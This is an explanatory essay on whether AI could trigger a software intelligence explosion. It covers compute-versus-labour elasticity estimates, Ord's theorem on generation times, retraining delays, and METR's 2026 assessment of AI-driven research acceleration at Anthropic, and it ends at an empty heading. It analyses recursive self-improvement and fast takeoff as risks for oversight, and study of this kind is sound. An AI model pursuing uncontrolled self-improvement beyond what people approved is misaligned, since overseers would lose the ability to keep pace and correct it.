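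If labour and compute are complements, a fixed amount of compute limits how fast research can go, however many researchers there are. Suppose α is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so that Y is also 1. If ρ is −0.2 and L grows without limit while K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−5), which is 32. Research can then never go more than 32 times as fast. If ρ is −0.4, the limit is 0.5^(−2.5), or just under 6. The table shows how many times faster research goes with more labour and the same compute.

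| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even a ceiling of 5.7 would let researchers do a year's work in about two months. But progress at the ceiling slows as ideas get harder to find. Suppose algorithmic efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months and each doubling takes a third more effort than the last. With unlimited AI researchers from the first day, efficiency would double about six times in the first year under a ceiling of 5.7, and about twelve times under a ceiling of 32. At today's pace it would double two or three times. A ceiling therefore prevents endless acceleration, but progress in the first year might still be too fast for a legislature to respond to.

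### From factories to AI research

Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research and took a value from manufacturing. The economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated the elasticity between labour and capital in American factories at 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that complementarity this strong would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

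Tom Davidson of Forethought replied in a 2025 research note, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* He pointed out that studies like this one usually compare workplaces whose ratios of labour to capital differ by a factor of about two, so applying the result to a millionfold increase in labour takes the formula far beyond the range anyone has tested. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers could become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their companies were as good as the best employee, a gain that alone would exceed a ceiling of 5.7.

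Davidson also expects laboratories to reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Economists find elasticities closer to 1 over long periods, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks AI researchers might invent such methods in days or weeks. A developer may need only one route to progress that uses little compute, such as better tools around a model or better extrapolation from small trials, whereas the formula treats both inputs as essential.

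He goes too far with a theoretical example in which unlimited AI researchers replace experiments completely by doing the arithmetic of a training run in their heads. AI researchers run on chips too, so this would use more compute than running the experiment.

Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0 because he considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This is a judgement about what abundant researchers could achieve, informed by conversations with people in the field, who disagree widely. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed that abundant AI labour would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, and they stressed how unsure they were.

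Davidson concludes that compute probably wouldn't hold back a software intelligence explosion until its later stages. However, the table shows that with a thousand times the labour, research goes 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2, so within his preferred range compute could already slow research by a factor of three. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow by a factor of 100,000 in under a year without more hardware.

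### What the formula implies about the past

The formula treats labour and compute alike, so if unlimited labour would speed up research less than sixfold, so would unlimited compute. One critic of Davidson's note showed that this fits the history of AI poorly. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown about a hundred-millionfold, and research labour perhaps a few thousandfold. If ρ were −0.4 and the two inputs had mattered equally in 2012, labour would now be so scarce that doubling a developer's compute would speed up its research by only about 1 per cent. Companies that spend most of their research budgets on chips evidently expect a much larger gain.

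This is a good reason to reject a strongly negative ρ for raw compute. It is weaker evidence against a strongly negative ρ when the formula instead counts near-frontier experiments, meaning trials close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown so quickly that a developer with far more chips can't necessarily run more of these trials. Davidson thinks the number of such trials the world could run has fallen over the past decade. He adds that algorithmic progress should have slowed if they were essential, but it hasn't.

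The choice between raw compute and near-frontier experiments also determines whether better algorithms relieve the shortage. If a developer can learn what it needs from models of a fixed ability, doubling algorithmic efficiency lets it run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Both inputs to research then grow, although the stock of chips does not. But if the experiments have to keep up with the frontier, efficiency gains don't help, because the developer uses the same gains to make its largest model more capable. A developer could avoid this for a while by pausing work on more capable models and learning from versions of its existing models that need less compute.

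### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for both versions. They assembled 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, one per company per year.

Their method uses the large fall in the price of compute relative to researchers' wages over the decade. Companies should have responded by buying more compute. Compute's share of their spending should have risen if it can easily replace labour, and fallen if the two are complements. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute.

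Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between research labour and raw compute, which suggests that the two are highly substitutable. Between labour and near-frontier experiments, they estimated −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because chips became cheaper while frontier training runs became much more expensive. Companies kept paying for the larger runs, as we would expect if their researchers needed them.

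These results lead to opposite forecasts. With an elasticity above 1, a software intelligence explosion happens if the return to research is high enough. Below 1, it happens only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves.

The data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, a company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. The second estimate therefore depends on how headcounts changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and they used job advertisements and salary websites to fill many gaps in the wage data.

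One reader of an earlier draft noted that the figures implied OpenAI's research compute had cost about $30 million, when the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. Whitfill and Wu replied that underestimating compute doesn't distort the elasticity as long as the error is unrelated to prices. Another reader doubted that companies divide their money as the model assumes. He guessed that Anthropic would gain much more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips, even though it spends more on chips. If spending doesn't reflect what each input is worth, neither elasticity is reliable. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, described the findings as inconclusive.

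The true elasticity could lie between the two estimates. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, calculate that if it is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but growth in labour alone counts only in proportion to labour's share of research spending. They put that share at about a third, which cuts r to a third of its estimated value. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, too low for self-sustaining acceleration. Davidson thinks returns would be comfortably high enough in the same case, partly because he adjusts r upward for improvements that the estimates leave out.

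### Gains that appear only at large scale

Near-frontier experiments matter much less if small trials reliably predict the results of large runs. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) presents evidence that the most important improvements of the past decade were hard to judge at small scale.

Researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that the algorithms for pretraining language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the ones they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, and adding published estimates for others brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

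Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and about 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute developers used in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

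A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Developers call this rule Chinchilla, after the 2022 model it was introduced with. It made little difference in small runs. The rule it replaced was wrong partly because it was based on smaller experiments, so developers had drawn the wrong conclusions from small trials about how to build large models.

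Together, these two changes account for a factor of about 1,300 in the reconstruction's 3,360-fold gain, or 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the estimated 22,000-fold gain is unexplained.

If future improvements are similar, small-scale experiments would often fail to identify the best methods. A method might look mediocre in every trial that a developer has enough compute to run, or even make small models worse, and still be the best choice at full scale. More AI researchers wouldn't solve this unless they could predict from theory which methods improve with scale.

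Scale-dependent gains also cast doubt on past measurements of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that share one design, a transformer that activates only part of its network for each token. The models appear to gain 63 per cent in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but nothing after an initial factor of two when compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size. Some of the progress that economists credit to researchers may therefore have come from growing compute, and that progress would stop if compute stopped growing. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem with existing estimates of r. The problem also weakens Davidson's point that progress continued while near-frontier experiments became scarcer, because larger runs could have kept the measured gains high.

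One possible reply is that researchers found improvements of this kind because they were looking for them. When training compute grows about fourfold a year, a method that works best at next year's scale is more valuable than one that only saves compute at this year's. If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers would look for other improvements. They might find gains like those in the public contest to train a small language model, where entrants made training 32 times faster without increasing scale. That is more than Gundlach and colleagues measured for a decade of published changes at small scale, although some of the contest's gains came from using chips more fully and from tuning to a single target.

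The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also give some hope that small trials can be informative. The largest transformer they trained for the comparison had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, yet its growing advantage over the LSTM was already visible. Testing a method at several small sizes can reveal a trend that a test at one size would miss. But the researchers knew which comparison to make, and they extrapolated a very long way from their results. An LSTM with different settings might also have done better, and the study ends in 2023, before reasoning models.

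### Dividing work among millions of agents

Inputs other than compute might also run short. In Jones's equation, duplicated effort lowers the value of each extra researcher but never limits the overall rate of progress. Even if λ is 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers make progress a million times as fast. Ho and Whitfill object that no number of brilliant researchers could complete years of AI research in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

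*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds to the standard model a limit on how much research can be done in parallel. Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, they cannot double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test more ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and combining their work.

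This limit could hold even with unlimited chips, but better tools raise it. If the tools improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the limit never matters. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion happens later than the standard model predicts. If they improve only fast enough for steady growth, automating research speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

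AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can read each other's code and results without years of training. Trammell therefore expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies also share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually train more varied agents, which could make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

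Nobody has a good measurement of this limit. *AIRA_2* (2026) contains a partial one, for a system in which many AI agents work on the same research problem. It models performance on a scale from 0 to 100:

P = 100 × g/(g+1), where g = a × log(ct+1) × log(bN+1)

N is the number of agents, t is the time they have, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the results. The logarithms mean strongly diminishing returns, since squaring a large number of agents only about doubles g. The formula can describe how quickly the benefit of extra agents declines. But it assumes that enough agents could approach a perfect score in any amount of time, however short, so it can't be used to detect the kind of ceiling that Trammell proposes.

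### Could data run out first?

AI researchers also need data to learn from. This matters least for mathematics and programming, where computers can generate and check practice problems. It is harder to get data for other skills, including some that AI research requires.

*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, presents both sides of the debate. In it, Davidson argues that AI systems will learn to use data far more efficiently, since people already do. An AI system that learned as efficiently as a person could master new subjects from a few human examples.

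Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, replies that efficient learning can't make up for data that doesn't exist. Much of what experts know about choosing experiments or running huge computing clusters has never been written down. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, a developer would need months of recordings to begin, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, describes a similar shortage today. To train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, his company needs people who are very good at writing such instructions, and there are few to hire.

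These objections are stronger for the wider economy than for AI research. An AI company already employs many of the relevant experts and can record their work. Data on which training methods work comes from experiments, which require compute, so a shortage of data in AI research is partly a shortage of compute. Cunningham and colleagues model a scenario in which AI systems keep getting better at improving algorithms while a lack of data limits their other abilities. Such a takeoff could be fast inside a laboratory and have much less effect outside it.

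Developers may also have relied on better data more than measurements of algorithmic progress suggest. Ho and Whitfill say that a software intelligence explosion would be less likely if most past efficiency gains came from better data. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test the effect of data. They cite a study that claims a tenfold gain for one carefully filtered dataset, but most older web datasets in that study were within a factor of three of one another.

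### Measuring substitution directly

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing records, and they propose experiments instead. One would give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team improves an algorithm. Another would test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. They also want controlled tests of how much past progress came from data.

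Gundlach and colleagues ran a version of the scaling test with small networks. No developer appears to have published a test that randomly varies both labour and compute. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a test among the evidence they wanted. They noted that it would be expensive and suggested using AI agents instead of human researchers to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

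A company would learn very little about whether limited compute puts a ceiling on research speed by doubling its researchers. With α at 0.5, doubling them speeds up research by 41 per cent if ρ is 0 and by 38 per cent if ρ is −0.4. A manager couldn't guess a difference that small, and most experiments couldn't detect it. With a hundred times the labour, the same values of ρ give speed-ups of 10 and just under 4. No company could hire a hundred times as many people for a test, but it could run a hundred times as many agents on a small research problem. Trammell proposes a similar test of parallelization, in which increasingly large groups of agents have a fixed period to make a small language model train faster.

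Some existing tests could be adapted to estimate how well research labour substitutes for compute. METR (2026) measures how agents' results on heavily studied optimisation problems improve as total spending on labour and experimental compute rises. Estimating substitution would require varying the two separately. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts, gives an AI researcher 40 GPU-hours to get the best score it can. The researcher chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs them. Repeating the test with 4 and 400 GPU-hours would show how much compute good judgement can replace, at least on small problems. Extending the answer to frontier training would require frontier-sized runs, which very few organisations can afford.

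## How short can one round of improvement become?

Even with unlimited researchers and chips, a developer would need time to design, train and test each new model. Until the new model is ready, the old one has to do the research. Jones's equation leaves out this delay, because in it the AI researchers can use every efficiency gain as soon as they find it.

Ord calls the time one round of improvement takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The kind of growth that is possible depends largely on whether this time can keep shrinking.

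### Smooth growth and growth in steps

Suppose an AI system's capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If every improvement takes effect immediately, A equals 1/(1−t) after t years. Capability reaches 2 after six months and 10 after about eleven months, and it grows without limit as t approaches one year.

If improvements take effect only when a successor replaces the old system at the end of each year, capability in successive years is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If successors arrive every three months instead, and each adds a quarter of A², capability is about 3.7 after one year and 3,200 after two. The three cases differ only in how soon an improvement starts to help with the next one.

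In the yearly case, capability still grows faster than exponentially. Exponential growth multiplies capability by the same factor every year, but here the factor rises from 2 to 3, then 7, then 43. Capability never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Ord reserves the term "singular growth" for growth that becomes infinite by a finite date, giving its graph a vertical asymptote.

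In the equations economists usually apply to self-improvement, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord finds smooth equations that avoid this, such as one in which A grows at a rate of A × log A, but they require a very particular relationship between capability and progress. When rounds have a fixed length, increasing returns normally make growth faster than exponential but never infinite.

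### Two conditions for infinite growth

Rounds might also get shorter as AI systems improve. If T₁ is the length of the first round and ΔA₁ is the gain in capability from it, Ord's theorem is:

A becomes infinite at a finite time if and only if
T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

Infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time, and their gains have to add up to more than any fixed number. Ord names the first condition after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinite sequences of ever shorter steps.

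The condition on time requires the total length of all the rounds to be finite, so it is not enough for each round to be shorter than the last. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length has no limit. The process would complete 82 rounds in five years and more than 12,000 in ten, but the number completed would always be finite. If each round takes half as long as the last, starting from one year, infinitely many finish within two years, and adding one point of capability per round is enough to satisfy the theorem. But if the gains also halve each round, starting from one point, they never add up to more than two points.

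So a fast takeoff needs both rounds that shorten quickly enough and gains that don't run out, and neither can make up for the lack of the other. Yudkowsky's k measures the return on each improvement, but not how long each round takes.

Ord points out that some measures of capability could become infinite harmlessly. For example, once a system stops making mistakes on a given kind of task, the average time it works on such tasks before making a mistake becomes infinite. The system might still lack creativity or be slow to learn anything new.

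### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Solomonoff described a similar feedback loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), before Yudkowsky's example of chip engineers who think faster each time they double the speed of their own chips. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that once AI systems matched the whole community of computer scientists, it would halve every two years, and faster still as the number of AI systems grew. With steady spending of $10 million a year, his equations gave infinite growth in about 11 years. He noted that such a result usually means the equations have stopped being valid, but he thought hundredfold growth in that time very likely.

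Ord simplifies the example into separate rounds, which gives the same schedule as Yudkowsky's. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table compares this schedule with a case in which no doubling can take less than three months.

| Years from the start | Doublings with no floor | Doublings with a 3-month floor | Speed with the floor |
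|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 times |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 times |
| 4 | Infinitely many | 5 | 32 times |
| 5 | – | 9 | 512 times |
| 6 | – | 13 | 8,192 times |

With the floor, progress no longer becomes infinite, but it is still very fast. Nine doublings take five years, instead of the 18 they would have taken at the original pace. Progress with and without the floor is identical for the first three years and nine months, so nobody could tell from data up to then whether a floor was coming. Ord concludes more generally that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth.

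Doubling time depends on both how long each round takes and how much it achieves, so it can shrink without rounds getting shorter. For example, three-month rounds could match the two-week doubling time at the end of the projection by Chan and colleagues if each round brought six doublings, a 64-fold gain. But one generation of AI researchers would have to achieve all six before its successors arrived, even as each doubling got harder.

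Ord thinks there is probably a minimum generation time, and he sketches how an intelligence explosion might go if there were one. At first, human researchers drive steady exponential growth. As AI systems take over the work, rounds shorten towards machine speed and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before, provided each round still multiplies capability by a constant factor. Finally, growth levels off, for instance because the algorithms approach the best that the hardware allows.

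Wiblin (2026) interviewed Ord in July and reports that Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. The theorem alone doesn't establish that, and Ord warns in his paper that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

### Fast loops and slow loops

An AI system can help improve its successors in several ways, and the time for one round ranges from seconds to decades. These lengths are rough:

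| What the loop improves | Length of one round | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's scaffold (the instructions and tools around a model) | Seconds or minutes to rewrite, often hours to test | The model's weights |
| Post-training | Days to weeks | The pretrained model and the chips |
| Pretraining | Months | The chips |
| Chip designs | Years | The machines that make chips |
| Chip-making machines | Years to decades | The underlying physics |

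The scaffold loop is short enough for thousands of rounds in a year, but Ord expects its gains to run out quickly because it changes only a small part of the system. An agent that rewrites its own instructions still has the same underlying model. Suppose the first rewrite makes an agent 10 per cent more productive, the second 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent, and so on. If each round takes an hour, the agent gets nearly all the available improvement, about 21 per cent, in its first working day. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved much more than this, but it was also limited by a fixed model.

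The short loops therefore do well on the theorem's first condition and badly on its second. The long loops have more room for improvement but repeat far less often. Ord estimates that replacing the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on today's chips could take decades, and he expects every loop to have some minimum length even after AI has greatly shortened it.

The loops also depend on one another. As in the apple-picking model, each better pretrained model can set off another burst of quick improvements. If those bursts die out before the next model is ready, the long-run pace depends mainly on how quickly developers can train new models.

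### What retraining adds

Eth and Davidson expect developers to shorten training runs as their algorithms improve. If a developer doubles training efficiency, it can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. In a research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson estimated how shorter runs would affect a software intelligence explosion.

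His central estimate is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double about six times, because the developer uses the sixth doubling to halve the training time. Acceleration then takes about 20 per cent longer. The effect is larger in more extreme scenarios. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, it takes two doublings with retraining.

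This calculation assumes that developers shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI fully automates AI research while training runs are still long and software is doubling roughly once a month. The table gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
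|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With 100-day training runs, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless developers shorten their runs beforehand or find large improvements that don't require retraining.

But capability still becomes infinite in every case, which Ord's theorem rules out if rounds have a minimum length. This happens because the model treats retraining as continuous, so each day's training immediately makes the AI researchers slightly better. If each model were trained separately and training took a minimum time, growth would slow to the pace that minimum allowed. The table is useful for judging how much retraining delays acceleration, but not how far the acceleration would go.

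Efficiency gains used to shorten training runs could have gone into making the model more capable. Cutting a 100-day run to 19 hours takes seven halvings, or a 128-fold gain in efficiency, with no gain in what the model can do. There is probably also a limit to how short a run can get. Training updates the network many times, and each update starts from the result of the one before, so adding chips can't make all the updates happen at once. Learning from long tasks also takes time, because an agent has to finish an attempt before anyone can judge the result.

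A developer can avoid some of the delay by retraining less often. Some improvements need no new training run, and others may need only further training of an existing model. A developer could also collect many pretraining discoveries and apply them in one run. It would lose time by starting too early, since the run would miss discoveries made soon afterwards, and by waiting too long, since its AI researchers would keep working with an old model. Forethought's tables leave out the improvements that need no retraining, so they may overstate the delay.

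### How long do rounds take now?

More public data exists on how long training runs take than on whole rounds of improvement. Epoch AI lists training times of 15 days for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and 95 days for GPT-4 (2023). Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100 days, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 89 and xAI's Grok 3 (February 2025) took 90. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, although training runs for the best-known models from 2023 to early 2025 stayed close to three months.

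Developers choose longer training runs because they get more computation out of the same chips, so longer runs aren't necessarily evidence against a fast takeoff. Epoch AI calculates that a run longer than about nine months isn't worthwhile, since a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. The same reasoning would favour shorter runs if algorithms improved much faster, so three months is a poor estimate of the minimum.

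Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted flagship models from seven developers and found that the average time between releases, across all seven combined, fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. On average, each developer released a model about every 15 weeks in 2025 (24 releases in total) and about every eight weeks in the first half of 2026 (23 releases). Forethought's assumption of one to two years between frontier models is out of date.

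A developer can release models often even if each one takes a long time to make. If a model needs a year of research, training and testing, and the developer starts a new one every two months, six are in progress at once. The developer then releases a model every two months, but an idea that goes in at the beginning still takes a year to reach the researchers who could build on it. Some releases are also old base models with new post-training. But employees may use a model for research before the public can, which makes the real loop shorter than an estimate based on release dates.

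Ord proposes requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the post-training stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. Those figures would be more informative about acceleration than release dates are.

### A time floor and the size of a lead

A minimum generation time limits the lead that a head start can produce, but that limit can still be large. Suppose a rival follows Solomonoff's schedule a year behind the leader, and neither can complete a doubling in less than three months. The leader is ahead by a factor of 2 after three years, 8 after four and 16 after five. The factor then stays at 16 because both double four times a year. If the minimum were one month, the same one-year delay would eventually give the leader an advantage of a factor of 4,096.

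The gap would grow or shrink if the two developers improved at different rates. If each round brought a larger gain than the last, the leader would keep pulling away even with rounds of fixed length. If gains stopped at a ceiling that applied to everyone, the rival would catch up. A developer with more chips might also finish its training runs sooner and fit in more rounds. A rival that doubled its capability every two months, while the leader took three, would close a 16-fold gap in two years.

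## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Leading developers don't have to report their generation times, so outsiders have mostly judged the pace of progress from released models. In August 2026 Anthropic let METR look at unreleased models too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development.

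METR's staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

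### Two years of progress in one

METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

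The unreleased models affect this estimate. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three recent ones between July and October. As thezvi notes, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

A single jump and a lasting change of pace look the same at first. A developer whose model is a year ahead of the trend has made two years of progress in one, even if progress then returns to normal. Later models' scores can show which one happened, because after a single jump they go back to rising at the old rate. Anthropic's newest models fit the faster pace better, and including them raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic gave in the system card for Haiku 5.5 (the technical report that accompanies the model). But three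 models that finished training within a few months of one another are a small sample for measuring a trend.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate also depends on how the benchmarks are analysed, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests the figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

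A slow starting point could account for much of the gap. If Anthropic's measured pace before October 2025 was a quarter below its normal pace, correcting for this would reduce the estimated acceleration from 1.9 to about 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gives an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 as one reason it might have overestimated the acceleration.

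Another reason is that AECI measures tasks with answers that are easy to check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such benchmarks leave out the messiness of real work. He reports that from June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. This extends the data in his September essay, which ended in July. He uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable records, so progress on real work may have sped up at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. Both companies' models may also be improving much faster on easily checked tasks than on the rest of research.

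Even so, the finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If the true figure is near 2, AI is already speeding up research more than many careful observers expected.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

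METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, which contributes to progress, but its growth hadn't sped up enough to explain the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but that none of them explains why it has lasted so long.

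METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR calls this judgement very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. The Decoder describes a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, whose median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold. In informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model in October put their gain at about twelvefold on average. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. The amount of code that Anthropic's developers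 produce had grown eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Ajeya Cotra thinks a doubled pace implies a large gain in productivity. She now works at METR, but she had no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she works backwards from the result in three steps.

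1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Algorithmic progress has to triple for overall progress to double. With other assumptions the factor is closer to 2.5, and Cotra allows for anything from 2 to 3.
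2. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute is no greater than it would have been anyway, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour. The range of 2 to 3 becomes a range of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more and more labour, and after several months the necessary gain might be about tenfold.

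Cotra notes that her figure is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls. But she calls it very uncertain and METR puts little weight on the polls, so the match is weaker than it looks. The second step also depends on how easily labour can replace experiments, which nobody has measured well. If labour and experiments are complements, with a substitution parameter ρ of −0.4, tripling algorithmic progress would take about 22 times the labour. Either AI has made Anthropic's researchers extraordinarily productive, or something else has contributed more than METR thinks.

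In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes much of the speedup to extra compute for research. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiments also need chips. If AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong incentive to buy them more chips, because otherwise they will have more ideas than they can test. In his model, algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the extra research compute is counted separately.

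In that model, AI would have to make labour more than seven times as productive to triple algorithmic progress if research compute stayed fixed. If research compute also tripled, tripling labour productivity would be enough. Tripling labour productivity alone would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.8.

This is partly a dispute about what to credit for the acceleration, because in Tadepalli's argument Anthropic buys the extra chips in response to AI's help. Someone who asks what would have happened without AI could reasonably credit AI with the acceleration from those chips too. But the distinction matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips is fixed. If half of the acceleration came from chips Anthropic had to buy, that half would disappear once it could buy no more. Tadepalli also concludes that his result supports regulation that restricts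 research compute.

### What Anthropic removed

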